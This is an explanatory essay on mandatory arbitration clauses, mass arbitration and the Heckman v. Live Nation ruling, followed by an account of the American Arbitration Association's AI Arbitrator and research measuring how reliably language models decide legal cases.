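EU law gives consumers more protection. Under a 2013 directive on resolving consumer disputes out of court, an agreement to use an approved dispute body doesn't bind consumers if they made it before the dispute arose and it would stop them from suing. Under a 1993 directive, unfair contract terms don't bind consumers, and the directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes some compulsory arbitration clauses. Neither directive covers employment contracts.

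Some courts elsewhere have also refused to enforce arbitration clauses in standard terms. Gonzalez and colleagues report that in 2024 Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that Binance's arbitration agreement was unconscionable (too unfair to enforce) and contrary to public policy.

### Many clauses, few claims

Horton found that 79% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, impose arbitration clauses on at least some customers or workers. Among those that sell to individuals, 82% impose them on at least some customers. Of the 582 clauses Horton collected, 77% expressly ban class actions and 78% contain a delegation clause.

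These percentages overstate how often people lose access to court, because some clauses are narrow. Horton counted the computer maker HP because it requires arbitration for disputes about a sweepstakes, although its customers can apparently still sue over a faulty laptop.

For employees there is an estimate of the number of people. Estlund (2018), in *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration*, cites a 2017 survey suggesting that arbitration clauses covered 56% of private-sector workers without a union, or about 60 million people. In 2016, only 2,879 of them filed a claim with the American Arbitration Association, the largest provider. Surveys suggest that about half of the clauses name this provider, so Estlund put total filings at 5,126. (That is double the Association's average for 2012 to 2016. Doubling the 2016 figure would give 5,758, which makes no difference to the argument.)

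Estlund then estimated how many claims these workers would have brought if they had filed as often as workers who were free to sue. The estimate depends on what counts as a court claim. The first and last rows below are Estlund's estimates, and the middle row applies the same method to lawsuits alone.

| Court claims included | Number | Expected in arbitration | Share actually filed |
|---|---|---|---|
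| Federal lawsuits | 26,300 | 14,700–33,500 | 15–35% |
| Federal and state lawsuits | 221,300 | 124,000–282,000 | 2–4% |
| The same, plus workers in federal group actions over pay | 571,300 | 320,000–727,000 | 1–2% |

The last row's figure of 315,000 to 722,000 "missing" cases a year depends on the assumption that 7,000 group lawsuits over pay covered 50 workers each. The middle row doesn't need that assumption, though it does rely on a rough estimate of state cases. In that row, at least 96% of the expected claims are still missing.

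Some of the gap may be harmless. Estlund acknowledges that large employers use arbitration more and may break the law less, and that some have internal complaint procedures that settle disputes early. But she doubts that early settlement explains more than a fraction of the gap. Her main explanation is that lawyers turn the cases down. In a survey of lawyers who represent employees, more than half said an arbitration clause makes them less willing to take a case.

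Defenders of arbitration say that ordinary workers can use it more easily because it is faster and cheaper. Samuel Estreicher, for example, argued that without it there would be a "cadillac" system for the few and a "rickshaw" for the many. This argument has some merit, since lawyers accept only about one in ten of the employees who approach them, even counting those who could go to court. But if arbitration were easier to use in practice, covered workers should file more claims than other workers, and they appear to file far fewer. Schwartz argues in *Claim-Suppressing Arbitration* that nobody should keep making the access argument without credible evidence.

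The filing figures don't show whether the missing claims had merit, or who wins the claims that reach an arbitrator. They are also a decade old, from before lawyers began filing arbitration claims by the thousand.

### Mass arbitration

Many companies had promised to pay most of the cost of each arbitration so that their clauses would look fair. That was cheap while almost nobody filed. In a mass arbitration, lawyers sign up thousands of people with similar complaints and file a separate claim for each, as the clause requires, so the company owes fees on every claim.

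Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 customers each claim $50 and the arbitration provider charges the company $1,500 per case. The company would owe $15 million in fees to contest $500,000 in claims. If each customer has a 30% chance of winning, fighting a case costs the company an average of $1,515, which is the fee plus an expected award of $15. Settling with everyone for $200 each would cost $2 million and save the company about $13 million. Each customer would get four times what they had claimed, before paying their lawyer.

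The same calculation supports the companies' main complaint, because even if the claims were worthless, fighting each one would still cost $1,500, and the company would have almost as much reason to settle. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Urges Supreme Court To Enforce Arbitration Agreements* calls the tactic abusive for this reason. But the companies wrote the clauses that require people to file one by one.

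Horton notes that Amazon faced about 75,000 claims and tens of millions of dollars in fees, and that in 2021 it dropped arbitration for customer disputes. TikTok later did the same. Other companies kept their clauses but changed the procedure. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Mass Arbitration Rules, Backs California Class Actions* lists three responses: running test cases before the other claims can go ahead, making claimants pay for frivolous claims, and refusing to pay the initial fees.

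After consumers sent more than 50,000 notices of claims, the department store Kohl's avoided a mass arbitration by refusing to register its arbitration clause with the American Arbitration Association for a fairness review. The Association closed the cases because its rules require registration. The consumers asked a court to order Kohl's to arbitrate, but in 2026 an appeals court refused because the agreement had left such procedural questions to the Association. Two gaming companies instead sued the law firms behind hundreds of claims, but a New York court dismissed the suit and ordered the companies to pay the firms' legal fees.

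### Heckman v. Live Nation

In 2021 Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, was asking a court to send one group of ticket buyers to individual arbitration, and it expected thousands of separate claims if it succeeded. To handle them, it turned to New Era ADR, an online company founded the year before, according to *Heckman v. Live Nation Entm't* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California. New Era sold annual subscriptions to businesses and advertised protection against mass arbitration. Live Nation became its first subscriber on 21 June 2021, and New Era published its rules for mass claims later that day. Ticketmaster added New Era to its terms on 2 July.

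Skot Heckman and three other ticket buyers sued in January 2022, alleging that Live Nation and Ticketmaster had broken competition law. The companies asked the court to send them to New Era, where the procedure would have worked as follows:

1. New Era groups similar cases into a batch. (The rules said both "five or more" and "more than five".)
2. One arbitrator takes the whole batch, and New Era can replace that arbitrator at its discretion.
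3. The arbitrator first decides three test cases. The claimants' side picks one, the company picks another, and the arbitrator settles how to choose the third.
4. Those decisions become precedent for the rest of the batch, and for similar cases that people file later.
5. Everyone in the batch must attend a settlement conference. Only afterwards can a claimant ask to leave, and only by showing that their case has no issues in common with the test cases.

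The test cases were confidential. A customer outside them couldn't take part and might not learn of a ruling until the company used it against them. The company was a party to every test case and knew the full record, but a customer who wanted to show that their own case was different would have had to do so without seeing the evidence in the test cases.

The rules were strict even for the customers in the test cases. These customers had no right to demand documents from the company, could normally submit only ten files of up to 25 pages each, and were limited to 15,000 characters for their closing argument. The companies' appeal brief, which dealt only with whether the case belonged in arbitration, was about 110,000 characters long.

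Live Nation argued that the arbitrator didn't have to follow the test cases, because the rules said only that the arbitrator "may" apply them. The judges thought it nearly impossible that an arbitrator would often decline to apply them, since that would defeat the purpose of the batch. Live Nation also compared the system to the way federal courts group similar lawsuits for preparation before trial. But in those courts the rulings are public, judges appoint lawyers to represent all the claimants, and unsettled cases normally go back to their original courts for trial.

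The ticket buyers had challenged the delegation clause itself, so under Rent-A-Center the court could decide whether that clause was valid. Under California law, striking down a clause requires unfairness both in how the company obtained agreement and in the terms themselves, though more of one makes up for less of the other. The Ninth Circuit found extreme unfairness in how Ticketmaster obtained agreement. Ticketmaster dominated the market, claimed to bind anyone who browsed its site, and applied new terms to old purchases. Customers might have to revisit the site just to use tickets they had already bought. Ticketmaster also promised "individual arbitration" in its terms, which the batch procedure contradicted. The court objected to the terms themselves because of the test cases, the lack of access to evidence, the choice of arbitrator and a one-sided right of appeal. It refused to enforce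 the delegation clause or the rest of the arbitration agreement.

As a second, broader reason, the judges held that Concepcion protects traditional arbitration between two parties, not a mass procedure like New Era's, so California could apply its old rule against class-action waivers. A third judge would have decided the case solely on the similar ground that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't cover this kind of arbitration.

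Lawyers for businesses dispute how far the ruling reaches. The Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024) calls it flawed, but also narrow because New Era's rules were so unusual. The court's first reason does depend heavily on those rules, but its second could threaten other mass procedures, at least in California. The Supreme Court declined to hear Live Nation's appeal in October 2025 without comment, according to Claims Journal's *Live Nation Rejected by Supreme Court in Consumer Antitrust Case* (2025). That decision left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

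Ticketmaster has since changed providers. Lee Hepner, who works for a group that campaigns against corporate power, argued that the change still left customers without a real remedy, according to TicketNews' *Supreme Court Rejects Live Nation Appeal Forcing It to Face Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). The ruling also did not free every customer from arbitration. A lower court in another part of the country ordered buyers of resold tickets to arbitrate, and they are appealing, according to Law360's *Ticket Buyers Ask 2nd Circ. To Nix Live Nation Arbitration*.

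In 2026 the same appeals court stopped workers from using early cases in a similar way. Four employees of a nursing agency had gone to arbitration separately. Two arbitrators found the agency's arbitration agreement valid and two found it invalid. A trial judge then relied on the two awards that found it invalid to free 255 other employees from their agreements. The appeals court reversed this because the agency had agreed to individual arbitrations and had not agreed to let one arbitrator's decision control hundreds of other cases.

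### Consent before and after a dispute

Online shopping would be impractical if customers had to read and negotiate the terms of every purchase. So there is a good case for holding them to ordinary terms they haven't read, as long as the terms are roughly what they would expect. Those terms could include using a private forum, if it is fair and affordable. Ware (2018) argues for treating arbitration terms like other terms in standard contracts. Under that approach, customers who accept a form don't necessarily accept everything in it, and courts can still refuse to enforce some terms.

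But clicking to accept terms is poor evidence that someone compared arbitration with going to court, or had any idea what claims they might later need to bring. In 2024 Disney tried to send a man's lawsuit over his wife's death to arbitration, citing terms he had once accepted for a free trial of its streaming service. She had died after an allergic reaction at a restaurant in a Disney resort. By Horton's count, 36% of the clauses might similarly apply to disputes unrelated to the original contract.

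The law treats many employment rights differently before and after a dispute. Estlund points out that a worker can't agree in advance to accept less than the minimum wage, but can settle a claim for unpaid wages once it exists. Federal law requires that older workers who settle age discrimination claims get extra payment and time to consult a lawyer. Estlund compares a bad arbitration clause to an agreement that the company president will decide all future complaints. Such an agreement would presumably be void because it would amount to giving up the rights themselves.

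Someone who agrees to arbitrate after a dispute has begun knows what happened and roughly what their claim is worth. They can ask a lawyer whether the forum is suitable, and the company has to offer something they prefer to suing. An opt-in rule, such as the one for the American Arbitration Association's AI service, protects people in this way only if they opt in after the dispute has begun and not through standard terms.

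The best argument for agreeing in advance to arbitrate is that companies may refuse later. If a customer has a £400 claim and court would cost too much, the company can wait for them to give up. An advance agreement prevents that. However, this argument justifies binding only the company, so the contract could let the customer choose between arbitration and court when the dispute arises.

Companies would have less reason to offer a contract that let customers bring class actions. Amazon's decision to drop its arbitration clause suggests how much that matters. It had required customers to arbitrate for years, but stopped after tens of thousands of them filed arbitration claims.

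## How an AI-led arbitration works

The best-documented example of AI-led arbitration is the AI Arbitrator, which opened on 3 November 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The Association limited it to two-party construction disputes in which both sides were willing to have the case decided from documents, with no hearing or witnesses.

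### A case from filing to signature

Suppose an electrician says a building contractor owes $20,000 for extra wiring, and the contractor replies that nobody approved the work. The steps below come from the Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), which took effect on the day of the launch. The Association's page of *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* lists no later version.

The electrician files online, with a short description of the dispute, the amount claimed and a copy of the arbitration clause. If the contract doesn't name the Association or its rules, both sides have to sign an agreement to arbitrate. The electrician also pays $2,500, which covers the Association's charges and the human arbitrator's pay.

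The contractor then has ten business days to agree to the AI-led procedure and send a brief response. If the contractor refuses, the electrician gets the $2,500 back. If the contract requires arbitration with the Association, the case then moves to one of its ordinary procedures rather than to court.

The contractor may also have agreed long before the dispute, since parties can accept the service before or after a dispute arises, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). If the contractor agreed in advance, the case can go ahead even if the contractor never answers. A homeowner could likewise agree by accepting a builder's standard terms. The platform already collects homeowner-related information about both parties, according to the Association's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026.

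Three rounds of written submissions follow, with up to ten business days for each. The electrician sends evidence and legal arguments, the contractor answers, and the electrician replies. The AI and the human arbitrator consider only these submissions, so they will ignore a point the contractor made in the brief response but left out of the later submission. To claim money too, say $6,000 for a damaged ceiling, the contractor has to file a counterclaim and pay another $2,500.

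AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the parties can correct the summaries. It also prepares an overview of the case with a timeline, which the parties can comment on. If the overview leaves out an email in which the contractor's site manager told the electrician to go ahead, the electrician can point this out, and the human arbitrator will see the comment.

After that, the parties see nothing until the final award. AI analyses each key issue, the human arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis, and AI drafts an award with brief reasons. Suppose AI accepts that the email exists but concludes that the site manager had no authority to approve extra work. The electrician gets no chance to answer that conclusion before the award. Parties to an ordinary arbitration don't normally see the arbitrator's draft either, but in an AI-led case, comparing the draft with the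 final award would show what the human arbitrator had changed.

AI also selects the human arbitrator from the Association's roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the Association removes that person and AI picks another. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and has five business days after the feedback stage to sign the award.

The loser can then ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. For example, the arbitrator can fix an award that gives the sum of $12,000 and $8,000 as $21,000. If the decision is based on a misreading of the email, the arbitrator can't reopen it, and the loser would have to persuade a court to annul the award. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness, so a loser who suspects the arbitrator approved the draft without reading it carefully can't question the arbitrator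 about it in court.

Both sides can agree at the start to a non-binding award, which is only advice, instead of a binding one. Until the July 2026 update, a fault in the filing form selected a binding award by default. Users now have to choose. According to the July notes, the platform handles only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California.

### Who makes the decision

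By accepting the rules, the parties consent to have AI "make a preliminary decision in the case", which the human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises. The Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, gives customers a rather different impression, saying that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own" and works mainly as "an analytical and summarizing tool". Diana Didia, the Association's technology chief, was closer to the rules in *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), her slides for a UN trade law body, where she wrote that AI performs legal reasoning and "drafts decisions".

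These statements don't flatly contradict each other, because of the words "preliminary" and "on its own". But a preliminary decision already names a winner and an amount, while a summary leaves the arbitrator to work out who should win. The parties agree to the rules, not the website, and the rules describe the procedure better.

Before the draft is written, a human arbitrator who disagrees with the AI's analysis of an issue can edit the analysis and have the AI generate it again. However, until July 2026 a software fault let arbitrators move on to the amounts in the award before giving the feedback that the platform required on key issues. Another fault let the award draw on an issue analysis that the AI hadn't finished. It is unclear whether either fault affected a real case.

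Some faults remained after the update. The platform could wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement, which a party could notice. It could also fail to produce the analysis of a key issue, which only the arbitrator could notice. The Association asked users who noticed either problem to get in touch so that it could check that the arbitrator had everything.

Critics worry that arbitrators will simply approve what AI has written. *The AI Arbitrator*, published on the Association's website in May 2026, predicts that arbitrators will instead be extra vigilant because they will know they are part of an important experiment. That may well be true of the first few cases, but their vigilance is harder to rely on once the work becomes routine.

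### Training and design

The Association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). The developers refined it with expert-labelled examples, and construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback on successive versions. The underlying models come from OpenAI, Lauren Feiner reported in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT*.

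"Trained" could mean more than one thing. Developers can fine-tune a model, using old awards to adjust its internal settings. Or they can leave the model alone and have software look up relevant documents for each new case, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Akin Gump uses the term fine-tuning, while the Association mentions retrieval-augmented generation in *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*. The system may use both. The distinction matters if someone challenges the result, because an arbitrator can read a document that the software looked up, but can't trace the effect of adjusted settings back to a particular award.

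The system assigns different tasks to several AI agents. Together they work through the parties' claims, the issues, the evidence and the law, according to the Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*. Ordinary software handles steps that need no interpretation, presumably including deadline calculations.

Quinn Emanuel sees predictability as an advantage of drawing on past decisions, but AI may also reproduce the habits of the arbitrators who wrote them. If the arbitrators in those 1,500 awards were too quick to reject claims for extra work without a signed order, the AI might be too.

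A new version of the underlying model can also change who wins. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude decided the same 99 disputes between consumers and a platform. Both versions reached the same outcome in 88 cases. In ten of the other 11, the consumer won under the older version and the platform won under the newer one. The platform's win rate rose from 86% to 95%.

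The newer version more strictly required claimants to prove their case from the documents, which may have been the better approach. The AI Arbitrator uses another company's models, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But its rules don't specify a model or version, so the electrician and the contractor could agree to the procedure without knowing which model would draft their award.

### What a test would have to show

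The Association evaluated the system against completed cases before the launch, according to Didia's slides. The benchmark was "human parity", not perfection. The slides don't include the results.

Human parity is a sensible standard, since the alternative is a human arbitrator who also makes mistakes. Testing for it requires knowing how often human arbitrators agree with each other. Suppose an AI picked the same winner as the original arbitrator in 85 out of 100 old cases. That would be a good result if a second human arbitrator would have agreed with the first in 80 of them, but a poor one if the second would have agreed in 95. The developers also couldn't have used the test cases in training, or the score would look better than it should.

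Once real cases have been decided, it would also be useful to know how often the human arbitrator changed the winner or the amount in the draft, though a low rate could mean either good drafts or careless review.

### Whether it is faster

The Association projected that a typical low-value case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gave the same figures. The Association also says that cases finish 20–25% faster.

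A drop from 60–75 days to 30–45 days is hard to reconcile with a 20–25% reduction. Going from 60 days to 30 is a cut of 50%, and going from 75 to 45 is a cut of 40%. With a 20–25% reduction, cases would take 45 to 60 days, which overlaps with the 30–45 day range only at 45 days.

The deadlines in the rules allow for a much slower case than the projection.

| Stage | Maximum, in business days |
|---|---|
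| Contractor agrees and responds | 10 |
| Electrician's submission | 10 |
| Contractor's submission | 10 |
| Electrician's reply | 10 |
| Feedback on the AI's summaries | not stated |
| Human review and signature | 5 |
| **Total** | **45, plus the feedback stage** |

Forty-five business days is nine weeks, or 63 calendar days if there are no public holidays. Even without the feedback stage, that is already within the 60 to 75 days the Association gives for an ordinary case. A five-day extension in each of the three submission rounds would bring the total to 60 business days, or 84 calendar days.

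The parties don't have to use all this time. Since July 2026, the platform has recalculated later deadlines from the date the previous stage actually ended. There are about 32 business days in 45 calendar days, so the parties would have to save at least 13 business days to finish within that period. Two companies that both want a quick answer could probably do that, but a contractor who would rather pay later has a reason to use every day available.

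AI can't shorten this part of the delay much. The parties' own deadlines take up 40 of the 45 business days, so even an instant award would save only five.

### Whether it is cheaper

The product page advertises cost savings of 35–45%. If this refers to the $2,500 fee, the Association must be comparing it with a fee of roughly $3,800 to $4,500. If the figure also includes lawyers' bills, the comparison could be quite different. With a flat fee, both sides at least know in advance what the forum will cost.

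Whether the $2,500 fee is reasonable depends on the size of the claim. Leaving aside other costs, the electrician needs a 12.5% chance of winning $20,000 to break even, while the contractor needs about a 42% chance of winning the $6,000 counterclaim. The service takes construction claims of up to $25,000, according to the National Law Review, so the fee is at least 10% of the amount at stake. The award can require the loser to repay the fee, which helps a claimant with a strong case. But the forum would be no use to someone with a $400 claim, because the fee is far larger than the claim.

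On 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch, the Association said in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that "early testing" had shown savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost. The product page now gives the same numbers as "early results from the AI Arbitrator". The figures didn't originally come from customers' cases, because the service had none before the launch.

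### How many awards there are

By March 2026, four months after its launch, the AI Arbitrator had not issued an award. Quinn Emanuel attributes this partly to the need for both sides to consent. That is plausible, since a party who expects to lose gains little from a faster and cheaper process. The procedure also takes long enough that a case filed in February would probably still have been open in March, but one filed in November could have finished by then, even with every extension.

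The number of awards generated so far is not public, and neither the product page nor the July release notes mention it. But the notes list faults in final awards, such as party names that didn't match the rest of the case, so the platform had generated some awards by then, though they may have been tests.

In *AI Arbitration Explained*, dated 17 July 2026, the Association still described the service as available only for construction cases, with more case types planned. The National Law Review reported that disputes between insurers and healthcare providers would come next, because there are many such cases over fairly small sums. According to Bloomberg Government, the Association also expects the service to cover consumer and employment disputes eventually.

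### The Resolution Simulator

The Association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which lets a party try out the AI's reasoning before filing. It takes submissions from one party and produces a non-binding simulated decision. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the launch on 4 March for construction disputes decided on documents. The law firm Dechert later said the simulator would be available in June, for commercial disputes as well. The July release notes list simulated arbitration among the products users can select.

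The electrician could use the simulator to learn that the claim looks weak without the site manager's email, then look for the email or settle. This could save both sides the cost of a case. However, the result is only as reliable as the electrician's account, because the contractor cannot add documents that the electrician left out or never had.

The simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator, which could give an advantage to repeat players. A company with hundreds of similar disputes could try presenting its argument in different ways and keep the one that gets the best result. A homeowner with one dispute would have less reason to pay for practice. Lawyers can't normally rehearse in front of the arbitrator who will hear the case, although they have always tried to predict what an arbitrator will think. Parties already use AI to simulate outcomes, according to Didia's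 slides.

### Services without a human arbitrator

Arbitrus, a private service, offers fully automated decisions. The Association has rejected that approach for its own service. Quinn Emanuel quote the Association's view that nobody would trust a system where you "press a button, and two seconds later it gives you the answer". JAMS, a competitor of the Association, has been more cautious than either. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that JAMS offered AI transcription and had issued guidelines only for cases about AI systems.

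Under the AI Arbitrator's rules, the human review takes up at most five of the 45 business days, so a service that removed it would shorten the longest case by about 11%, or more if it also gave the parties less time. The larger saving is probably the arbitrator's pay, although the Association doesn't publish how much of the $2,500 that is. But the parties would lose the chance that a person will catch a mistake. They would also take a greater legal risk, because it is uncertain whether US courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

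Little reliable public information is available on how many disputes Arbitrus and similar services have decided, or how often the losing side paid without going to court. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these services are a working alternative to the AI Arbitrator or are mainly being marketed as one.

The argument for full automation is strongest for small claims. The parties to a $20,000 dispute can afford to have a person check the AI's draft. But an hour of an arbitrator's time could cost more than a $400 claim is worth, so the parties may get no decision unless it is fully automated.

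## How well AI decides cases and what a human reviewer adds

Researchers have started to measure how often AI decides cases wrongly and how many of those mistakes a person would catch. Whether a forum can safely drop the human arbitrator depends on both. Most of the results come from models that have since been replaced, so it matters which model each study tested.

### The same appeal before judges, students and GPT-4o

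In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. Posner and Saran first published the GPT-4o result in January 2025.

In the case, which was based on a real one, a trial court had convicted a senior officer of helping an allied army commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The question on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Participants received either a precedent that required this proof, which supported reversing the conviction, or one that didn't, which supported upholding it. The experiment also varied the defendant's character, which should have made no difference to the legal question. He was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and publicly mocked the tribunal.

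GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. (The percentages follow from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.)

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
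| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

The defendant's character made little difference to GPT-4o or the students. The judges, however, upheld 93% of convictions when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56% when he was sympathetic, although none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o and the students as formalist, meaning that they applied the legal rules and ignored everything else.

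GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than the judges did, but it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported reversal. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding. Posner and Saran also suspect that the model leans towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail.

The judges' results are also odd because they upheld more convictions when the precedent supported reversal. With only about eight judges for each version, this could be chance. They also had just an hour, and three of them gave reasons that contradicted their own decision, which GPT-4o never did.

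Posner and Saran repeated the test 14 times, using other settings of GPT-4o and newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 12 of the 14, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But the gap with the students could still be large, averaging 33 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 11 in the original GPT-4o test. Some models that could read the full documents, rather than the summaries GPT-4o had to use, did respond to the defendant's character.

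GPT-5 seems to be even more formalist. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges and GPT-5 had to decide which state's law applied to a claim for damages. GPT-5 followed the law every time, whichever court it was supposed to be sitting in.

### Why closer rule-following may not mean better judging

Posner and Saran reject many readers' conclusion from the GPT-4o result that AI is better at judging than people are. Their main reason is that the law students decided in much the same way as GPT-4o. If following precedent made GPT-4o the better judge, they argue, law students would also be better judges than experienced federal judges, which few people believe.

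This seems less decisive than they think. The experiment tested only a small part of what judges do, and students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's character but worse at most other parts of the job, such as deciding which witness to believe.

They also argue that no set of rules covers every situation, so a judge who sometimes departs from the rules can prevent absurd or unpopular results. On this view, the judges' inconsistency is partly a strength. Posner and Saran concede that there may be no objective way to tell whether the judges or GPT-4o decided the appeal better.

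They contrast this with bail decisions in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. Researchers could check that prediction against what happened. In a simulation, following a statistical model instead of the judges could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime. Few civil disputes depend on a single prediction that someone can check later.

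Two companies that negotiated a contract may well want an arbitrator who applies it strictly. A customer who clicked to accept a company's terms has less reason to want that, because the company wrote them. Posner and Saran suggest letting AI decide low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, with human judges able to review the results.

### A Polish exam for adjudicators

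Members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, must pass an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave this exam to three models under the same time limits as human candidates. The models could search statutes and past rulings, while human candidates had to rely on memory. Both the official examining committee and GPT-4o marked the written judgments.

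| Model | Multiple-choice test | Written judgment, marked by the committee (pass mark 50) | Written judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's 40% score is misleading because service limits meant it could answer only 30 of the 50 questions. It got 20 of those right. The written judgments were much worse. All three models scored zero for their use of legal provisions. Some of the provisions they cited didn't exist, and GPT-4.1 made up a legal problem that wasn't in the case.

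The account of the marking is also inconsistent. Claude is criticized for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case required one. At least one of these criticisms must be wrong, though correcting it would hardly raise 37 points to a pass.

GPT-4.1 was poor at deciding cases but did far better at routine checks. On 101 past cases, it correctly answered 98.6% of yes-or-no procedural questions, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal.

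GPT-4o's marking gives forums reason to doubt that a second model can replace the human reviewer. It was given the correct legal analysis, yet it gave high marks to all three judgments and barely distinguished the best from the worst. These results are from 2025 and cover one exam case, with one attempt per model, so they are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

### Better advocates and the order of argument

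A judge should be open to a good argument, but the result shouldn't depend too much on who has the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how far AI meets this standard. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Another 20 models or settings acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument from each side before choosing a winner.

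The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each would win about half the time. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests, the study measures persuadability as

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the result is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points above an even split.

On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to 90% of the time, and about 66% to 79% when the judge was a large commercial model (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro).

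Some of this is how advocacy should work, since a better advocate may find a legal point that the other misses. The study has no human judges for comparison, and they too respond to good lawyers. But the models may also be responding to something that lawyers wouldn't value. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side, and neither rated GPT-4o the weakest advocate, as the AI judges consistently did. (The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so they are not much of a standard either.)

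A model that is hard to persuade can still be a poor judge. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest persuadability score when set to reason as little as possible. But it changed its decision 58% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, so it was probably close to guessing.

Larger models changed their decisions less often. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. If a model gives its usual answer 92% of the time, two runs will disagree in between 8% of cases, if the variation comes from a few difficult cases, and 15%, if it is spread evenly. The last column below applies this calculation to each model. It is only a rough guide, because the study measured reruns without arguments from the parties.

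| AI judge | Decisions that changed when the order was reversed | Changes to expect from rerunning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% |

Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order in which the two sides are presented has a substantial effect on almost all the models. That looks right for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the changes in Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions may be only ordinary variation between runs. Some models also favoured whichever side came in a particular position. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, chose the side it read second about 59% of the time. This would help respondents, because claimants usually argue first.

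### Consistency and bias between the parties

Tests outside law suggest that AI models answer less consistently as questions get harder. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 16 models gave the same answer on a rerun 94.3% of the time on an easier set of questions and 91.1% on a harder one. For many models, swapping the order of the options changed more answers on the harder set than on the easier one, though it changed fewer for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

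Rewording a question is a separate test from repeating it. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a model can improve on one test while getting worse on the other. In a legal example of rewording from *Judge AI*, the defendant's character began to affect GPT-4o's answers when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of ruling on it as a judge.

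A forum could advertise that its AI gives the same answer every time even if that answer is wrong or depends on how the instructions were phrased. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models answered 30 questions about contracts 12 times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 21 of the 30 right all 12 times. The study counts repeated wrong answers separately because they would otherwise make a model look more reliable.

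A consistent system can still favour one kind of party. In the experiment described earlier with two versions of Claude, the newer version ruled for the platform more often. Without knowing who should have won, nobody can tell whether the newer version was biased or the older one had been too generous to consumers.

### Agreement with past decisions is not correctness

Researchers often work around this by treating the original decision as the right answer. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) did so when they tested three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 104 Indian motor insurance disputes and 351 domain-name disputes.

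Scoring a model by how often it agrees with past arbitrators can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose the arbitrators decided 80% of cases correctly. A model that copied them perfectly would score 100% for agreement but be wrong in 20% of cases. A model that decided 90% of cases correctly, and whose mistakes were independent of theirs, would agree with them only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 for cases that both get right, plus 0.1 × 0.2 for cases that both get wrong).

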